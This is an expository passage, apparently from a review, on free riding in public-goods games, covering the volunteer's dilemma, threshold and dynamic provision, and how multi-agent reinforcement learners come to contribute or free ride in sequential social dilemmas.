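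The distinction matters because evidence that others are contributing can have opposite effects. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will contribute with probability q. In the assurance game in the table, contributing is the better choice when q is above one half, so such evidence encourages the agent to contribute. In chicken, contributing is better when q is below one half, so the same evidence discourages it. In the prisoner's dilemma, q doesn't affect which choice is better. Telling agents that others are already contributing could therefore help with the start-up problem but make late free riding worse.

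The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats chicken as a collective action problem but not as a free-rider problem, on the grounds that chicken has no incentive not to contribute that endangers efficient supply. That seems too strict for chicken games that arise from a public good. In the table, two contributions would give the pair 6 in total, but once one agent has contributed, the other does better by holding back, and the pair ends with 5. One agent then uses the good without contributing, and there is too little of it. The encyclopedia's own example of the city police service, which is worth supporting when few others do but not when millions do, has much the same structure.

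Heckathorn also describes a game in which contributing is a mistake for everyone. If each contribution in the table added only 1, two contributors would end with −1 each instead of the 0 they would have had by doing nothing. Self-interested players avoid this loss, but players who each want to please the other contribute anyway. Heckathorn's example is his own extended family, which spent too much on gifts until the adults agreed to draw names and buy one present each. A designer who rewards agents simply for contributing could cause similar waste.

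### Large groups and privileged groups

Whether larger groups do worse, as Olson expected, depends on the good. Suppose the 24 agents in the first example share a fixed total benefit, so that newcomers reduce everyone's gain. With 48 agents the stopping point falls from 58 to 16, and with 60 nobody contributes. If the good is non-rival, the stopping point stays at 58 no matter how many agents join. The loss from stopping there still grows, because more agents would have benefited from further units.

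Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that larger groups should often do better. When the cost of a good hardly depends on how many people share it, a larger group has more resources and is more likely to include a few people keen and able enough to supply it. Oliver's review *Formal Models of Collective Action* (1993) explains that theorists often build the group-size effect into their models without noticing. Large groups do worse if the model divides a payoff by the number of members, and better if the payoff depends on the raw number of contributors. The same caution applies to experiments with learning agents. A researcher who adds agents to a field without enlarging it also makes food scarcer, so a fall in planting would not show that numbers alone cause free riding.

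Oliver also finds Olson's claim ambiguous. Olson came close to defining a large group as one in which nobody's contribution is noticeable, which would make his conclusion true by definition, but then said in a footnote that it was a claim about real groups. His critics accept that unconnected, self-interested people will not make contributions too small to matter, but they deny that contributions in a group with many members must be that small.

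*A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) models a group whose members interact repeatedly and are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute. In this model, adding members strengthens the temptation to free ride, but it also makes cooperation more attractive.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the good to pay its whole cost alone. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a developer who owns 50 of the 1,000 homes near the threatened school. The developer stands to lose $1 million, so paying the entire $100,000 legal bill still leaves a gain of $900,000. They also retell a true story from the political scientist Russell Hardin about an industrialist who was willing to spend $27,000 on campaign contributions to obtain a tax change worth $15 million to him and $150 million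 to others.

Heckathorn calls a game privileged when every player gains by contributing, no matter what the others do, so there is no dilemma. Olson's privileged group needs only one such member, and the others may still do better by free riding.

Wealth can matter as much as interest. When a good is accelerating, a small contribution may achieve almost nothing while a large one reaches the steep part of the curve. In the simulations by Oliver and colleagues, contributing was often worthwhile for a rich member with a moderate interest in the good but not for a poorer member with a stronger interest. For this reason, FAO's *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* says that "interest" must be defined before predicting whether rich or poor users of a shared resource will contribute more. For a learning agent, the equivalent of wealth might be speed, or a position close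 to the work.

A privileged group can still supply too little. On the steeply decelerating curve, the developer would pay for the second $10,000 of legal work, because two percentage points are worth $20,000 to someone with $1 million at stake. But the developer would stop spending before reaching the amount that is best for the neighbourhood. The same happens in the example with 24 agents if one of them gains ten times as much as the others from each unit. That agent would contribute until G reached about 96, even if the other 23 contributed nothing, but the best level for the group is now nearly 99.

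## Why each agent prefers that another one pays

The stopping point determines how much of a good self-interested agents will supply, but not which of them will supply it. Suppose that two developers, rather than one, each own 50 of the homes near the threatened school. Each would come out $900,000 ahead by paying the whole $100,000 legal bill, but $1 million ahead if the other paid. So both may hold back, and the school may close even though each would rather pay the whole bill than let that happen.

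### When one contributor is enough

Diekmann (1985) modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of N agents decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. If at least one volunteers, all N receive a benefit b, and additional volunteers don't increase it. Every volunteer pays the full cost c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets 0. Diekmann connected the game to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968, in which witnesses to an emergency are less likely to help if others are present.

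An agent that expects somebody else to volunteer saves c by abstaining. An agent that expects nobody else to do so gains b − c by volunteering. Neither choice is always better, so agents may end up randomising. Suppose all of them abstain with the same probability q. They will only randomise if both choices pay the same on average:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)).

The left side is the payoff from volunteering. The right side is the payoff from abstaining, which is b unless all N − 1 other agents abstain too. It follows that q^(N−1) = c/b, so each agent abstains with probability

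q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)),

and nobody volunteers with probability q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives the results when the cost is a fifth of the benefit.

| Agents | Chance that a given agent volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The group does worse than it could because an average of about 1.6 agents volunteer when one is enough, and sometimes none do. Each agent's expected payoff is b − c regardless of group size, the same as if it always volunteered, so it gains nothing from having 99 others who could volunteer.

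In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that players volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that rounds without any volunteer became rarer, contrary to the theory. They attribute this to noise in people's choices. If everybody has some small chance of volunteering regardless of the incentives, a large enough group will nearly always contain a volunteer.

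Learning agents produce similar noise during training, because they have to try actions that do not look best. If each of 100 agents explores enough to volunteer 2.5% of the time, only 8% of rounds have no volunteer, compared with 20% in the equilibrium. A group might therefore look more dependable in training than after its designers switch exploration off.

Requiring only one volunteer to act makes failure less likely, but larger groups still fail more often. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) analyses a version in which several agents may offer but only one has to act. If the group draws that agent at random from those who offered, and c/b is again 0.2, the chance that nobody offers is about 1% with two agents, 4% with five and 6% with ten. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) instead lets the cost of volunteering fall exponentially as more agents volunteer.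 A larger group can then be more likely to produce the good, if the cost is low enough.

### Everyone wants one volunteer, but not the same one

The volunteer's dilemma also has N equilibria without randomness. In each, one agent volunteers and the others abstain. The volunteer would lose b − c by stopping, because the good would disappear, and any other agent would lose c by volunteering too. With five agents, b = 1 and c = 0.2, the volunteer gets 0.8 and the other four get 1 each. The five agents' total is 4.8, compared with 4 when they all randomise.

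The prisoner's dilemma and the five-player token game each have only one equilibrium, and it is bad for everyone. The volunteer's dilemma has N equilibria in which exactly one agent volunteers. Each of these is efficient, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse, but each agent prefers the N − 1 in which another agent volunteers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar conflict in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. Everyone is better off under some sovereign than under none, but different people would do better under different sovereigns, and fighting over the choice can leave them without a state.

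More volunteering is not always better, either. If all five agents volunteer, each gets 0.8, no more than when they randomise, because four of the five contributions achieve nothing. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, therefore objects to the common practice of calling volunteering "cooperation" and abstaining "defection". He reserves "cooperation" for the shared probability of volunteering that gives everyone the highest expected payoff. In this example that probability is 0.55, which raises each agent's expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.87. But it is not an equilibrium, because an agent that always abstains while the others volunteer with probability 0.55 gets 0.96.

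If the same agents play repeatedly, they can take turns. Raub points out that they can still disagree about who goes first, because agents that discount the future prefer to pay later. Suppose two agents alternate and γ = 0.9. The one that starts pays a discounted total of about 5.3c, and the other pays about 4.7c. This difference is small compared with the 10c an agent would pay if it paid every time, so one would expect agents that can take turns at all to agree on who starts.

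*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) examines groups whose members have different costs. In the randomised equilibrium, agents with higher costs volunteer more often, even though the agent with the lowest cost is the obvious volunteer. Suppose two agents both value the good at 1, but providing it costs one agent 0.1 and the other 0.4. Each must abstain just often enough to make the *other* indifferent between volunteering and abstaining. The low-cost agent therefore abstains 40% of the time and the high-cost agent only 10%.

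Agents that learn separately may not settle on the randomised equilibrium. Suppose one of two agents happens to volunteer slightly less often than the equilibrium requires. The other then gains by volunteering more, after which the first gains by volunteering even less. This continues until one always volunteers and the other never does, and early luck may decide which is which. Copies that share one policy and cannot tell themselves apart cannot split into these roles, so the failure rates in the table are more relevant to them.

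### When several agents have to contribute

*Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) studies goods that are provided only if at least k agents make a fixed contribution. If exactly k agents contribute, no agent gains by changing its choice, because the good would be lost if a contributor stopped, and an extra contribution would add nothing. But if k is at least two and contributions are not refunded, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a lone contributor would lose its contribution without producing the good. Threshold goods therefore combine the start-up problem with each agent's preference that others contribute.

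An agent's contribution makes a difference only when exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, set the benefit of the good at 1, so an agent is indifferent when the probability of making that difference equals the cost. They illustrate this with four agents, a threshold of two and a cost of 0.2. If each agent contributes with probability p, the condition is

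3p(1 − p)² = 0.2,

where 3p(1 − p)² is the chance that exactly one of the other three contributes. It has two solutions, at about p = 0.08 and p = 0.69. Zero is an equilibrium as well.

The lower solution is a tipping point. If all four agents contribute with a probability slightly above 0.08, each gains by contributing more often, and the probability rises towards 0.69. If they start slightly below 0.08, it falls to zero. Even at 0.69, the good is not supplied about 9% of the time. If the cost were higher than 0.44, the equation would have no solution, so agents that all behaved alike would contribute nothing. Yet at a cost of 0.5, any two of them could supply the good and leave all four better off.

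Nöldeke and Peña proved that when the threshold k is fixed at two or more, the expected payoff and the chance of getting the good both fall as the group grows, even in the best symmetric equilibrium. With a threshold of six and a cost of 0.2, contributions stop once the group has more than 22 members. They present this as support for Olson, and within their assumptions it is. But the effect depends entirely on the agents having no way to sort themselves into contributors and non-contributors. If a group of 23 could agree on which six members would contribute, it would supply the good every time.

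Palfrey and Rosenthal also examined a rule that refunds contributions when there are too few of them. Under this rule, an agent in the four-agent example loses nothing by contributing when too few others do, so the tipping point at 0.08 disappears and any small chance that others will contribute is enough for contributions to start rising. The refund barely changes the higher equilibrium, because each agent still does better if two of the others contribute in its place. The agents contribute with probability 0.695 instead of 0.689, and the good fails to appear 8.8% of the time instead of 9.2%.

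### Waiting for somebody else to finish

Agents that act step by step can also wait to see whether another agent contributes. For example, a public good may lack one last unit that either of two agents could supply. Once the unit is supplied, each agent gains a reward of 1 on that step and every later one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the unit is worth b = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each agent. A lone agent would supply it at once if doing so reduced its reward by less than 10.

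With two agents there is an equilibrium in which each supplies the unit with probability p on every step until one of them has done it. Both choices must again be worth the same:

b − c = p × b + (1 − p) × γ × (b − c).

An agent that supplies the unit now gets b − c. If it waits, the other agent supplies the unit on this step with probability p, and the waiting agent gets b without giving up c. Otherwise, they face the same choice one step later, when supplying the unit is still worth b − c, discounted by γ.

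If the unit costs 2, the equation becomes 8 = 10p + 7.2(1 − p), which gives p = 2/7. The probability that neither agent acts on a given step is (5/7)² = 25/49, so the pair loses 25/24 steps on average, or about one. If the unit costs 5, the equation becomes 5 = 10p + 4.5(1 − p), p drops to 1/11, and the average loss rises to 100/21 steps, or nearly five.

At the higher cost, an agent saves 5 instead of 2 when the other one contributes. It also loses less from each step of delay, 0.5 instead of 0.8, because the good is worth less to it after subtracting the cost. So agents wait longest to make contributions that are only moderately worthwhile.

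Each agent expects to end with b − c, just as in the one-shot game. At a cost of 2, the pair gets 16 of the 18 it would have had if one agent had acted at once, and at a cost of 5 it gets 10 of 15. Part of the loss comes from both agents supplying the unit on the same step, which happens in one case out of six when the unit costs 2. At that cost, the average delay rises from about one step with two agents to 2.2 with ten, even though any of the ten could end the wait.

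Agents may also wait because they do not know how much the others value the good and hope that someone who values it more will contribute first. *Time Dynamics and Incomplete Information in the Private Provision of Public Goods* shows that when information is incomplete, a finite group both delays and undersupplies the good. In an infinitely large population the delay may vanish, but the undersupply remains.

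The agents eventually finish the good and supply exactly the right amount, so a researcher who looked only at the end of a long run would miss most of the problem. The loss comes from the earlier steps, when all the agents could have had the good but were still without it.

### Contributions that depend on what is already there

Most public goods need many contributions, and agents can see how much of the good exists before they decide whether to add to it. Fershtman and Nitzan (1991) showed in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* that seeing this amount can make free riding worse. If agents contribute less when more of the good exists, a unit that one agent adds today leads the others to add less tomorrow. Each agent can then free ride on future contributions as well as present ones.

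How much this matters depends on whether agents can take contributions back. A park can be turned back into building land, for example, but a bridge can't easily be turned into private goods. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2014) compares the two cases, and *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016), by the same economists, uses a simpler version that yields exact numbers. Each of n agents gets α√g per step from a stock g that never wears out, and gives up one unit of its own consumption for each unit it adds to the stock. The table gives the level at which the stock settles when α = 4 and γ = 0.75, if agents respond only to the size of the stock.

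| | Formula | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | (αn / 2(1 − γ))² | 576 | 1,600 |
| Agents cannot take units back | (α / 2(1 − γ))² | 64 | 64 |
| Agents can take units back | (αn / 2(n − γ))² | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The middle row shows the earlier stopping point, where m(G) = c. Here one more unit adds α/(2√g) to each agent's reward per step and subtracts 1 from its contributor's reward.

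When agents can take units back, the stock settles much lower because an extra unit lasts only one step. On the next step the agents bring the stock back to its usual level and share out the excess. The contributor enjoys the unit once and then recovers 1/n of it, so it stops adding when

α/(2√g) + γ/n = 1.

With three agents, this happens at about 7. The stopping rule m(G) = c therefore overstates what agents will supply whenever others can dismantle or use up the good.

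The 2014 paper proves that when contributions are irreversible and the stock wears out at any fixed rate, the highest level at which the stock can settle approaches the best level as agents become more patient. Without wear, the best level remains n² times the level that agents reach, however patient they are. The need for upkeep seems to let patient agents sustain more of the good.

All these results assume that agents respond only to the current stock. Agents that remember how the stock built up can do better. In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews proved this for a group that funds a project over many rounds, without refunds, and sees only the running total. If the members are patient, have similar preferences and have enough time, equilibria exist in which they essentially complete the project. In these equilibria, the members pay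 in instalments and continue only while the total keeps to schedule, so an agent that skips a payment saves a little but loses everyone else's later payments.

This result is compatible with Fershtman and Nitzan's because the two concern different reactions. In Fershtman and Nitzan's model, agents give less when the stock is larger, so a contribution displaces other contributions. In the equilibria of Marx and Matthews, an agent's contribution keeps the others contributing, because they would stop after a shortfall.

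Agents that look only at the stock should produce more of the good when they can't take contributions back, but agents that follow the best available system of threats should produce at least as much when they can. Battaglini and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient agents can sustain the best path when units are recoverable, because they can punish a shirker by drawing the stock down to its low level. When units are not recoverable, the harshest punishment is to stop adding, which is too weak to sustain the best path exactly.

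Battaglini and colleagues tested these predictions on 129 students in groups of three or five. After every period a die roll ended the game with probability one quarter, which creates the same incentives as γ = 0.75. The table shows the stock after about ten periods.

| Group size | Could players take units back? | Predicted if players respond only to the stock | Median observed | Best possible by then |
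|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| 5 | Yes | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| 3 | No | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| 5 | No | 42 | 350 | 800 |

The direction of the effect clearly favours the simpler theory. Threats could have kept the stock at 520 in a three-player group with recoverable units, but the median group had 16. Players in groups with recoverable units gave generously at first and then took much of it back. Withdrawals made up 28% of all decisions in groups of three and 36% in groups of five.

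But when players could not withdraw, the stock reached about seven or eight times the level the simpler theory predicts. Generous early contributions explain part of this gap, because nobody could undo them. Players also gave more after the rest of their group had given more, even when the stock was the same, so they were not responding to the stock alone.

For trained agents, the prediction should depend on what information their policies can use. An agent whose policy uses only the current stock cannot punish others for their past actions, while an agent with memory could. But it would have to learn to punish by trial and error, and students who understood the rules barely managed to do it.

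### Free rider or specialist?

In an equilibrium with one volunteer and four abstainers, the four benefit from the good without contributing to it. Diekmann calls their choice "freeriding". It would not count as free riding in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's usage, because the abstainers do not make the supply inefficient. Both uses are reasonable, but they refer to different facts about the abstainers, and three tests help distinguish these facts.

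One test of total supply is whether a contribution from the idle agent would give the whole group more than the agent gives up. It would in the token game, but in the volunteer's dilemma a second volunteer would lose c without adding any benefit.

Another test for free-riding is to add up what each agent has gained and given up, over a period long enough to include several turns, and check whether the contributor would want to swap places with the idle agent. The longer period matters because an agent that leaves the planting to others may be hauling water or keeping watch, or it may be about to take its turn. The volunteer who gets 0.8 while the others get 1 would want to swap. Two agents that do different jobs and give up similar amounts have little reason to swap.

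An idle agent is free riding, in the sense used here, only if it would not itself gain by contributing. If it would gain, it has misjudged what the others will do or has learned badly.

| Idle agent | Would the group gain if it contributed? | Would the agent itself gain? | Does it bear a similar cost elsewhere? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player who keeps its tokens | Yes | No | No | Free riding that reduces supply |
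| Abstainer when another agent always volunteers | No | No | No | Free riding on a fully supplied good |
| Abstainer whose turn comes next round | No | No | Yes | Division of labour |
| Abstainer when nobody volunteers | Yes | Yes | No | Failed coordination or faulty learning |

The second row has a free rider but no shortage. Making that agent contribute would reduce the group's total. If the designers object to the unequal burden, they should have the agents rotate the job or compensate the volunteer.

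Agents can supply the efficient amount of a public good while the wrong agent contributes. Suppose contributing reduces one agent's reward by 0.4 and the other's by 0.1, but the first always contributes and the second always abstains. The abstainer passes the supply test because a second contribution would be wasted. Yet the pair's total reward would rise by 0.3 if they switched roles. The supply test therefore has to cover replacing a contributor as well as adding one.

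Counting which agents did the work does not show whether the others were free-riding. The river-cleaning groups that Radke and colleagues trained earned more with fewer cleaners, so the additional apple pickers were not reducing the group's reward. To test for free-riding when a few trained agents or language models do nearly all the cleaning, a researcher would have to restart the run from the same state, make an idle agent clean, and measure the change in its own reward and in everyone else's.

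## Free riding as a learned policy

An agent in a Markov game cannot choose to contribute in a single action, as a player in the five-player game can. In the two grid-world games that Leibo and colleagues built, an agent could step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still, and an episode lasted 1,000 steps. None of these eight actions is cooperative or selfish in itself. A step to the left may take an agent towards a patch that needs work or towards something to eat. Even the planting action in the berry field can either spread the most common colour or undo another agent's planting. Only a whole policy can be described as contributing or free riding, and policies differ by degree, since one agent may plant twice as much as another.

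### From policies to a payoff table

Leibo and colleagues reduce such a game to a small payoff table, as if each agent chose once between two kinds of policy. The researcher picks a behavioural measure, such as how much an agent plants per episode, and scores every policy on it. Policies above an upper threshold count as cooperative, those below a lower threshold count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The researcher then draws policies from the two sets, lets them play each other for many episodes, and averages the returns for each pairing.

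This gives four numbers. R is what each agent earns when both policies are cooperative, and P is what each earns when neither is. When one cooperative policy meets one defecting policy, the cooperative one earns S and the defecting one earns T. The game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The last two inequalities are called greed and fear. The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which two agents would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Formally, a sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose average returns satisfy these inequalities from at least one starting state.

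One of the two games, Gathering, has no public good, but it shows how the method works. Two agents collect apples, and an agent hit twice by the other's beam drops out for a while, leaving all the apples to its rival. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated attacking as defecting and measured how often an agent fired while both were in play. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are close by when one catches the prey. Different settings produced chicken, stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas.

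*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) applied the method to environments modelled on the stag hunt, averaging each pairing over 5,000 episodes. The trained agents settled on foraging alone, although both would have earned more by hunting together. Foraging is safer when the partner may not join the hunt. This is a start-up problem rather than free riding, because a forager gains nothing from its partner's hunting.

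### Schelling diagrams

With more than two agents, a full payoff table becomes unwieldy. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its two curves show what one agent earns by contributing, C(k), and by free riding, F(k), when k of the others contribute. The table gives invented returns for five agents, in berries per episode.

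| Others who contribute (k) | Agent contributes, C(k) | Agent free rides, F(k) | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | Free riding |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | Contributing |
| 2 | 34 | 30 | Contributing |
| 3 | 40 | 44 | Free riding |
| 4 | 43 | 50 | Free riding |

A game with N agents is a sequential social dilemma if C(N − 1) is greater than both F(0) and C(0), and F(k) is greater than C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both. The payoffs in the table meet all these conditions. Everyone earns 43 if all five contribute and 10 if nobody does, and a lone contributor earns 4.

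The table also shows where the group can settle. If nobody contributes, no agent gains by starting. If three contribute, each of them earns 34 berries and would earn only 30 by stopping, while each of the other two earns 44 and would earn only 40 by joining. The five agents then earn 190 berries in total, compared with 215 if everybody contributed. Du and colleagues also describe the minimum viable coalition size, the smallest number of contributors who each do better than they would if nobody contributed. Here it is two, so two agents that started together would get past the start-up problem.

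Hughes and colleagues write the conditions for fear and greed using the total number of cooperators, and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, repeats them. Taken literally, these conditions compare a free rider with a contributor in the same group. The comparison that matters is between one agent's two options, which the two curves of the diagram show. If the organiser of the five-player game multiplied the pot by six, every player would gain by contributing, but a player that kept its ten tokens would still end ten ahead of those who contributed. The literal condition for greed would therefore hold in a game without a dilemma.

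The N-agent definition also has no counterpart to 2R > T + S. Suppose the fifth contributor in the table added nothing to anyone's harvest. The group would then earn 210 with four contributors and only 200 with five, but the game would still count as a social dilemma. An agent on the "defecting" side of such a diagram may therefore be skipping work that would reduce the group's total earnings.

### The choice of measure and threshold

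The payoff table depends on which policies the researcher puts in each set. For example, suppose two agents share a good that is worth 8√G to each of them when its supply is G, and supplying each unit lowers the supplier's payoff by 1. One policy supplies nothing, another supplies 8 units and a third supplies 32. Each row below uses a different pair of these policies as the cooperative and defecting ones.

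| Units from the cooperative policy | Units from the defecting policy | R | S | T | P | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 24 | 14.6 | 22.6 | 0 | No dilemma |
| 32 | 8 | 32 | 18.6 | 42.6 | 24 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 32 | 0 | 32 | 13.3 | 45.3 | 0 | Chicken |

The environment and rewards are the same in every row, but supplying 8 units counts as cooperation in the first row and as defection in the second. Each row correctly describes a choice between two particular policies, though none of them shows whether the environment itself is a prisoner's dilemma. A finding that it is one is much more convincing if it holds for several thresholds and for policies in the middle of the range.

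The behavioural measure can also mislead. A count of plantings is the same for an agent that spreads the common colour and one that keeps replacing it. A count of beam shots does not distinguish hits from misses, or attacks from self-defence. Measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes the supply of the good would be better, but it requires running the environment again without that behaviour.

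Researchers often choose the two sets by how the policies were trained. Leibo and colleagues took their cooperative policies for Gathering from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defecting policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. The two sets may therefore also differ in skills unrelated to aggression, such as finding scarce apples. Hughes and colleagues produced free riders for their river-cleaning game by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the other agents a small group reward to encourage them to clean. This guarantees that the free riders do not contribute, but it leaves out policies that clean only when the river is very dirty, which may be what a self-interested agent would learn.

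### What learning adds

An agent has to learn how to contribute before it can do so. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. They explain that the harder skill is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack. Payoffs alone don't predict this difference, since both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma. Public goods probably resemble Wolfpack in this respect, because planting or cleaning usefully takes more learning than eating does. An agent that never plants may look like a free rider when it is just bad at planting and would itself gain from doing it.

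Delay makes the benefit of contributing hard to learn, even for an agent that knows how to contribute. Suppose an agent eats a berry on one step in five, at random. Over a 100-step trial it eats 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If planting gains it two berries per trial, it needs about 32 trials with planting and 32 without before the difference is twice its standard error. If planting gains it only half a berry, it needs about 512 of each. Learned estimates of future reward reduce this noise but do not remove it. Sharing a good among more agents can therefore make contributing harder to learn as well as less rewarding, if each agent's own benefit shrinks. An agent that doesn't contribute because it has failed to detect a real gain to itself is not free riding.

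Patience does not always favour cooperation, either. Agents that discounted the future less defected more in both of the games Leibo and colleagues studied. In Gathering, this is probably because the reward for removing a rival comes later, when the attacker has the apples to itself. A long horizon helps agents learn any behaviour with a delayed payoff, including harmful behaviour.

A policy can also make contributions depend on the state of the good. In a field with few plants of the common colour, planting may have led to more reward than eating, while in a richer field it led to less. Training then raises the probability of planting in poor fields and lowers it in rich ones. The agent ends up contributing until roughly its own stopping point, without ever calculating m(G) and comparing it with c. Köster and colleagues compare such learning to habit. If another planting would still be worth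 more than c to the group, stopping there is free riding, and the agent doesn't need to reason about the others to do it.

Such an agent would count as a contributor in a poor field and as a free rider in a rich one. A researcher who compares two agents' scores should therefore observe both in the same states.

The policy that earns an agent the most reward keeps changing as the other agents learn. Early in training, their random exploration may supply part of a public good. An agent can learn to rely on those contributions and keep the same policy for some time after they stop. If it would now gain by contributing, its failure to contribute is an outdated response that more training could correct. If it still gains by not contributing, it is free riding, even if it would have learned to contribute with different partners.

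The amount of exploration can decide where a group ends up. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment. Let z be the logarithm of an agent's probability of cooperating divided by its probability of defecting. With time in suitable units, z changes at the rate

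D − ηz,

where D is how much more the agent expects to earn by cooperating than by defecting, and η is the strength of exploration. The second term pulls the agent back towards choosing evenly, so a strong preference for defection weakens. That helps to keep the environment productive, which in turn makes cooperation more valuable. At an intermediate η, agents that care enough about the future can end up mostly cooperating from any starting point. With too little exploration, some groups settle on defection instead, although their rewards are the same.

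### Retraining one agent against fixed partners

A researcher can test whether an agent is free riding or has learned badly by freezing every other agent's policy and retraining that agent alone. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a learner whose partners are frozen faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If the retrained agent gets more reward by contributing less, free riding is advantageous against those partners. Frozen partners no longer learn, but they can still react, so a partner may stop planting after a shortfall if its policy includes that response.

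| Agent before retraining | Result of retraining | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Earns more by contributing less | Free riding pays, but the agent had not learned it |
| Contributes | Does not earn more by contributing less | Contributing is in the agent's own interest |
| Does not contribute | Earns more by contributing | The agent had learned badly, or its policy was out of date |
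| Does not contribute | Does not earn more by contributing | Free riding if others supply the good, possibly a start-up problem if nobody does |

The bottom two rows are the hardest to tell apart because the retrained agent may fail for the same reasons as the original. To guard against this, a researcher can give the agent a bonus for planting until it plants well, then remove the bonus. If the agent keeps planting and gets a higher return than before, it had lacked the skill. If it stops planting and its return rises, the incentive was against planting all along.

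Comparisons of returns before and after retraining should use the agent's own discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.9 is right not to give up one berry for an extra 0.02 berries on every later step, but without discounting, those gains add up to almost 20 berries over an episode of 1,000 steps. Someone who compared undiscounted totals would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned badly.

The result also applies only to the partners in the test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that independent learners can overfit to the agents they trained with. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes new agents that trained against frozen partners, some of which gave different weights to others' rewards. The new agents learned to cooperate more or less often depending on their partner's behaviour. Self-interested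 agents that had trained together in a prisoner's dilemma learned to defect unconditionally. The same agent may therefore have reason to free ride in one group and contribute in another.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, measured this dependence on training partners by freezing trained policies and recombining them. Their 448 contributors and 192 free riders had permanent roles and could learn only where to move on a ring of 64 places. They measured how tightly contributors clustered, with random placement scoring about 1. When tested with randomly moving free riders, contributors that had trained among such free riders scored 24.7, while those that had trained among free riders who were also learning scored 11.0.

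The same experiment shows that the group's payoff can drop without free riding. When only the contributors learned, the total payoff was 1,759, compared with 2,199 when everyone moved at random. Each contributor produced the good at a fixed rate wherever it stood, so total production could not fall. The payoff fell because the contributors crowded into the places where the good was most plentiful and got in one another's way. This is still a conflict between individual and group reward, but making agents contribute more would not have solved it.

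### What simpler learners do

In the simplest, stateless form of Q-learning, an agent stores one value for each action. After taking an action, it moves that action's value part of the way towards the reward it received. It does not observe what the other agents did. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) studied groups of five such learners that repeatedly chose whether to contribute one unit. In one version, each contribution returned 0.9 to every agent, so the contributor lost 0.1 while the group gained 3.5 overall.

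With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, agents contributed about 85% of the time after 500 rounds, averaged over 100 runs, although agents that learned only what increased their own reward should have drifted towards contributing nothing, apart from some exploration. When each contribution instead returned 1.1, so that agents gained by contributing, they contributed at a similar rate across a wider range of learning rates.

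Exploration explains only part of this. The agents chose actions with probabilities proportional to e^(value/T), with the temperature T set to 0.5. If they had accurately learned the average reward of each action, they would have contributed 45% of the time, because a loss of 0.1 hardly matters at that temperature. They would contribute less than 5% of the time only at a temperature below about 0.034.

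Mintz and Fu attribute the high level of contribution to each agent's reward depending mostly on what the others do. A fast learner probably mistakes the effect of the others' behaviour for the effect of its own action. With a learning rate near 1 and no weight on the future, an action's stored value is roughly the last reward it brought. If all five agents hold back at once, each stores a value of 0 for holding back. If they later all contribute, each earns 3.5 and stores that for contributing. At T = 0.5, an agent with these values holds back only about once in 1,100 rounds. The values come from a round in which everyone contributed and a round in which nobody did, so they don't reflect the 3.6 it would have earned by holding back while the others contributed.

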